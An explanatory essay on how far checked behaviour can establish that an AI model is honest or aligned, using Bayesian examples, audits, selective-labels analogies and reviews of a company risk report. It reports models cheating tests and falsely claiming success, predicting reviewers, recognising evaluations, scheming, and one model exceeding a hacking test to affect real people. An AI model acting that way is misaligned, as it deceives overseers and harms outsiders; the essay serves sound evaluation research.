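A company deciding whether to rely on a trained model must judge it mainly by its record, which covers only cases someone could check. The argument's fifth step is that success on those cases can't distinguish between any two models that differ only on the others. This is true, but a good record does make many other kinds of bad model less likely, because checking would expose them. The value of the record therefore depends on which kinds of model were plausible before the checks.

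### What a hundred passes can establish

Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is honest, a 30% chance that it predicts the reviewer's judgments, and a 20% chance that it is merely careless. A careless model fails 5% of checks. The other two always pass, because the reviewer checks only snippets that the reviewer can judge. By Bayes' rule, after n passes in a row,

probability that the model is honest = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95^n).

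| Passes in a row | Honest | Predicts the reviewer | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| 50 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 100 | 62% | 37% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

Most of the rise in the probability of honesty comes from the first 50 passes. The odds between honesty and predicting the reviewer stay at 5 to 3, because every pass was certain under both hypotheses. No number of further passes can therefore raise the probability of honesty above 62.5%.

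The evidence is still useful because it almost rules out carelessness, so checks help most when the main worry is incompetence. If the company had started with an 80% chance of carelessness and a 10% chance of each of the other two possibilities, 100 passes would have raised the probability of honesty from 10% to 49%.

A good record on checked cases can lower the accuracy we should expect on uncheckable ones. Suppose a model could be honest, careless, or predicting the reviewer's answers. The honest model is right on all 20 uncheckable snippets, and the careless one is wrong on 5% of snippets of every kind. The reviewer-predicting model answers "safe" on all 20, of which 12 are safe. Expected accuracy on the 20 is 87% before any checks and 85% after the model passes 100 checks. Those passes nearly rule out the careless model, which would be right 95% of the time, and shift some of its probability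 to the reviewer-predicting model, which would be right only 60% of the time.

The 62.5% ceiling depends on an honest model and a model that predicts the reviewer being exactly equally likely to pass each check. If predicting the reviewer is harder than answering honestly, and a model doing it fails one check in 1,000, then 1,000 straight passes would raise the probability of honesty to 82%. If instead the reviewer makes a predictable mistake on one check in 1,000, an honest model would fail those checks, so 1,000 straight passes would lower the probability to 38%.

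### Bounds and random audits

People will disagree about the starting probabilities. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to do without them, which is to ask how good or bad the missing data could possibly be. Suppose a company can check 70% of its model's answers and finds that 99% of those are good. Then

lowest possible overall rate = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0 = 69.3%,

highest possible overall rate = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 1 = 99.3%.

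The 30-point gap is the share of answers that nobody checked. Checking more answers of the checkable kind would make the 99% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap.

The range narrows if the company assumes that failures are at most ten times as common on the unchecked answers as on the checked ones. The overall rate is then at least 96.3%. Nothing in the checked data supports the figure of ten, so the company would need some other reason to believe it.

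A random audit narrows the gap without such an assumption. Suppose the company draws 300 of the uncheckable cases at random, and an expert later settles each one, perhaps after weeks of testing, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on uncheckable cases is below about 1%, which puts the overall rate of good behavior between about 99.0% and 99.3%.

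A much smaller audit would change the Bayesian calculation. A model that predicts the reviewer, and so is right on 60% of uncheckable snippets, has a 0.6% chance of getting ten of them right in a row. Ten audited successes would therefore raise the probability that the model is honest from 62.5% to 99.6%.

An audit is reliable only if the company draws the cases at random from those the model will face, the expert judges them correctly, and the model behaves the same when it expects an audit. Even then, an audit of 300 cases can't rule out rare failures. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. The expert may also be unable to judge some cases. If the expert can settle only 240 of the 300, the other 60 could all be failures, so the failure rate could be 20% or more.

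### Grue, bail and biopsies

Philosophers, economists and medical statisticians have all met versions of this problem. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

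Goodman concluded that fitting past observations doesn't by itself make a generalization trustworthy. He proposed that people rightly prefer terms such as "green" that they have often used in successful predictions. In Bayesian terms, "grue" does no harm because it starts with a tiny probability. A company can't as easily dismiss the policy "say what the reviewer would believe", which is much simpler and has no exceptions. The same policy looks as contrived as "grue" when it is described as "answer correctly if the reviewer can check, and otherwise say what the reviewer would believe".

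The selective labels problem arises when someone's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, researchers can observe whether a defendant comes back to court only if a judge releases that person before trial. Even if an algorithm accurately predicts how released defendants behave, researchers won't know how accurate it would be for people like those judges detain.

Researchers can partly get around this because some judges are more lenient than others and courts often assign cases to them roughly at random. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained, and those people's outcomes provide some of the missing data. A company could similarly use its most skilled reviewers to learn about snippets that the others can't judge. Neither method helps with defendants whom every judge would detain, or with snippets that no reviewer can judge.

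In medicine, verification bias occurs when doctors are more likely to check some test results than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a quick test comes back positive for 60 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then biopsy all 150 patients who tested positive and a random tenth of the 850 who tested negative. If the biopsy is always right, they would expect to find 4 patients with the disease among the 85 who tested negative. The biopsies would then confirm 64 cases, including the 60 that the quick test caught, so the test would appear to catch 94% of cases when it really catches 60%.

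The doctors can correct the figure because they chose the 85 patients at random. Each represents ten patients, so the 4 missed cases represent 40, and the test caught 60 cases out of 100. If the doctors had done no biopsies on patients who tested negative, the test would have appeared to catch every case, and they would have had no way to correct the figure.

A similar bias may affect what researchers know about misbehaving models. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, points out that the misaligned models found so far were easy to recognize. These models wrote out their bad reasoning, made little effort to hide their behavior, and misbehaved in invented scenarios. Developers' success in fixing them is good evidence that developers can fix problems they can see, but much weaker evidence about models that hide their misalignment well, since researchers are least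 likely to have found those.

### Predicting choices from a world model

Bounds like Manski's assume nothing about the model. Someone who knows that a model is competent and what it is trying to achieve might be able to predict more. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much more, under four assumptions.

1. The model acts as if it has a world model, an internal account of what causes what.
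2. In the training environment, this account correctly predicts the effects of every available decision. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
3. The model chooses whatever it expects to bring the highest utility, which is a score for how good the outcome is.
4. The observer can see the utility as well as the decisions and the circumstances.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half. The AI will now treat people who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

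The observer knows how the treatments work for the 40% of patients who already had that level, but nobody has seen how they work for the other 60% once the second drug has changed their blood pressure. Treatment A could therefore work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the training data perfectly. In the first, A works for 80% of patients on the second drug and B for 20%. In the second, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An AI with the first world model would choose A and an AI with the second would choose B, although they behaved identically in training.

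Sometimes an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest version of their first theorem, treatment B is ruled out if

(share of all patients seen to benefit from A at the new level) − (share seen to benefit from B) > share never seen at that level.

In the example the difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, well below 0.6. If 90% of the training patients had already had the new level of blood pressure, and the shares seen to benefit were 0.8 and 0.3, the difference of 0.5 would exceed 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B. Conversely, the theorem also shows that whenever no decision meets the condition for being ruled out, some world models fit everything the observer saw but lead to different choices from one another.

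Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumptions. The table shows the smallest possible advantage of each treatment over the other, from the AI's point of view. A figure above zero would rule out the other treatment, while −1 means the AI's behavior in training gives no information.

| What the observer knows | Smallest advantage of A | Smallest advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold and everyone takes the second drug | −0.4 | −0.8 |
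| The same, but the AI's beliefs match reality only approximately | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with a good test result at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| There is no second drug, but 90% of the new patients have that blood pressure for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

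The last row illustrates their third theorem, which holds for any training data. If the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Observing the AI in more environments helps, because each environment rules out some of the world models that fit the others.

The row about the AI's own idea of health comes closest to the code reviewer's problem. A model that aims to satisfy the reviewer pursues something that usually goes with the truth but isn't the same. According to Bellot and colleagues, an observer who assumes no relationship between the intended goal and the model's own goal can infer nothing about the model's choices in new circumstances. Knowing how the two goals relate in training allows some inference, but with wider bounds.

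These are worst-case results. They count every world model that fits the data as possible, however strange, just as the theorem of Friedl and colleagues counts every student that earns a perfect score. An observer with good reason to think some world models more likely than others could predict more than the bounds allow, but that reason would have to come from something other than the AI model's behavior.

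### Transfer to tasks nobody can grade

Many developers hope that good performance will carry over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, consider whether this will happen in AI models that do alignment research. They distinguish the true task, which developers want done, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. For instance, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

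We can reasonably expect some transfer, since a model that predicts such results well may have learned a lot about what drives other models' behavior. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, a model could become excellent at predicting their results without getting better at the true task. Measuring the transfer would require grading the experiments the model designs, and the developers turned to a proxy because they couldn't do that reliably.

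The optimistic view is that reinforcement learning on a widening range of tasks, most of them automatically checkable, will improve models at everything else too. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. Its supporters can point out that models write well even though no program can verify that an essay is good.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is the wrong kind of example. People can judge writing even without exact criteria, so developers can train models directly on those judgments. Models probably write well because they received feedback on writing and similar tasks, not because skill at mathematics and programming spread to prose. Human feedback can't teach models to do well on tasks that people systematically misjudge.

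The reply removes a piece of evidence for transfer but doesn't show that transfer fails. Optimists can still cite the experiments in which students trained only on easy cases did well on hard ones, although the experimenters had the answers to those hard cases. But Bowkis and colleagues note that bad behavior seems to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A developer who had watched these models only on solvable tasks could have badly underestimated both figures. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, though, and their graders could see the cheating. Neither side has measured behavior on the unchecked tasks they disagree about.

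Several pieces of reassuring evidence may also all fail together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each suggesting that a new model isn't scheming, by which they mean covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose each study is certain to find nothing if the model isn't scheming and has a 50% chance of finding nothing if it is. If the probability of scheming starts at 50%, ten independent studies that find nothing would reduce it to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, the studies would find nothing even if the model were scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and more studies that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

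### A risk report and its reviewers

AI companies already have to make judgments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior in general and that the company has missed. It gives four grounds:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models;
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial;
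- the particular training that these models received;
- the results of the company's alignment assessment.

The report says two of these grounds make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Its conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four supports alone. Separate pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent. If models can recognize tests and behave well during them, both the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment would look better than they should. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

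In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

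An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on good behavior carrying over to unchecked cases. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, the argument holds whether the model is honest or only appears to be. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and it works only if developers can measure what a model can do, including what it could do without anyone noticing.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result is evidence of low risk only to the extent that it would be less likely if the model were dangerous. Suppose an assessment gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. That result should raise someone's confidence that the risk is low from 50% to only about 54%.

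Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's evidence without adding new observations. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public version could not have reached themselves. For this reason, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Cotra also notes that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

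This uncertainty also arose in another set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

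Both explanations predict good behavior in tests the model recognizes. Their predictions differ for real use and for tests the model mistakes for real use. Another 43 runs of the same kind would therefore do little to show which explanation is right, even if the model behaved perfectly in all of them.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Better evidence requires observations that the competing hypotheses predict differently. An expert could plant flaws that the ordinary reviewer will miss but a capable model should detect. Answering "safe" would then reveal that a model is predicting the reviewer's judgment.

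As in the vault, though, a model might predict the better-informed person instead. Suppose the 30% in the first example is 20% for a model that predicts the ordinary reviewer and 10% for one that predicts the expert. Testing with enough planted flaws would rule out the first, and the probability of honesty would rise to 83%. More tests of this kind couldn't raise it further, because the remaining two hypotheses make the same prediction about every planted flaw. Experimenters can try to tell them apart by changing what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with contrasting documents.

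Researchers can also look inside the model. Hubinger expects capable models to become harder to judge by their behavior, because they will get better at acting aligned during tests. It is less clear that they will get better at doing so without thinking about the test, and researchers may be able to detect such thoughts in a model's internal activity. Hubinger also recommends evaluating models on records of real use, such as researchers' work inside AI companies. These records are harder to distinguish from live use than invented scenarios are, although a sufficiently capable model might notice that they come from the past.

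Some answers become available later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research problems that people solved after the models' training cutoff. The models can't have read the solutions, but the experimenters can use them to grade the models' judgments. Similarly, a company could ask a model about old code that reviewers couldn't judge at the time but that someone has since found a flaw in.

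The answers that emerge over time aren't a random sample, though. Attackers and researchers find some flaws and miss others, so a snippet with no known flaw may still be unsafe. Settled research questions may also be easier than open ones. Later answers are therefore a form of selective labels. They are most useful where the answer would have emerged whatever it was, as when a company schedules an exhaustive test of certain snippets in advance.

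For cases whose answers will never become available, a developer needs a theory of how training generalizes. Bowkis et al. and Hubinger both call for one. To test it, researchers could train models in many ways, including some deliberately given a known flaw, and predict how each will behave on cases kept out of training. Hubinger suspects that the strongest evidence for a training method will eventually have to come from such trials. A theory that only explained results after the fact would provide little reassurance, since the persona and reward-seeking accounts can each explain much that way.

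Researchers could test such a theory only on checkable cases, so the original problem returns, but in a milder form. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never learn. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown in the laboratory that each element has its own pattern of spectral lines, and were using those patterns to identify elements in the Sun. They couldn't collect a sample to check, but they had tested the method on known substances and had good reason to think that atoms behave the same way everywhere. Some confirmation came in 1895, when chemists isolated helium on Earth. Astronomers had noticed its spectral line in sunlight in 1868, when it matched no known element.

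A theory of generalization would need a similar reason to expect the same mechanism in checkable and uncheckable cases. This is harder to establish for AI models than for atoms, because a model may be able to distinguish the cases its supervisor can check and behave differently on the others. A useful theory would have to predict when training produces models that do this. Researchers could test that prediction by training a model with a supervisor whose blind spots they know.
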